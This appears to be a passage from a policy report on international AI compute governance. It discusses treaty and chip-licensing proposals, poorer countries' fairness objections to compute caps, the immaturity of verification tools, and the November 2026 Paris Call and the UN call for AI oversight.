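The most ambitious proposals, several of which Ansari collects, would limit how much compute anyone may use. Belfield proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that stop working at a set number of operations, backed by licences and a register of chip owners. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty whose parties verify each other's compliance.

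The main objection from poorer countries is that a cap on training compute would make today's inequality permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967, and asked all other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. India refused to sign and called the treaty discriminatory.

How far the objection applies to AI depends on the design of the rule. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on each new model would immediately constrain the richest companies. Sarvam's largest model used 7.4 × 10^23, so even if its training compute quadrupled every year, Sarvam would not reach the cap for about three and a half years. The unfairness would come from the models the leaders already had. If the largest of these used about 10^27 and their owners could keep them, a newcomer would need to train ten times more efficiently to match them under the cap. At the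 rate of progress Epoch AI estimated, that would take a little over two years, during which the leaders could also improve their models without much new training. A treaty could shorten this advantage by making the leaders retire models above the cap, or compensate for it by guaranteeing other countries access to those models.

A limit on chips would be harder on poorer countries than a limit on models. Hospitals, universities and weather services need chips too, and a licensing system run from Washington or Beijing would give those governments power over these institutions. Ansari counts concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to compute governance.

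Verification is also not ready. Ansari found that the tools a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant chips that count their own operations, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The tools available now are cruder. Cloud companies keep billing records, and software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use, though only in tests where nobody was trying to hide it. No government covered in his review of existing rules has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

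### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

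The laws don't give poorer countries shared alerts, so the promise to share them could matter more to these countries than any other promise. With six governments taking part, most poorer countries would still receive no alerts.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Every poorer country has a seat at the UN, but not in Sacramento or Brussels. But the General Assembly can't bind the United States or China, where nearly all frontier developers are. The deadline falls years before tamper-resistant chips that count computation could be in wide use, so a framework agreed on time would have to rely on published test results, incident reports and cloud companies' records.
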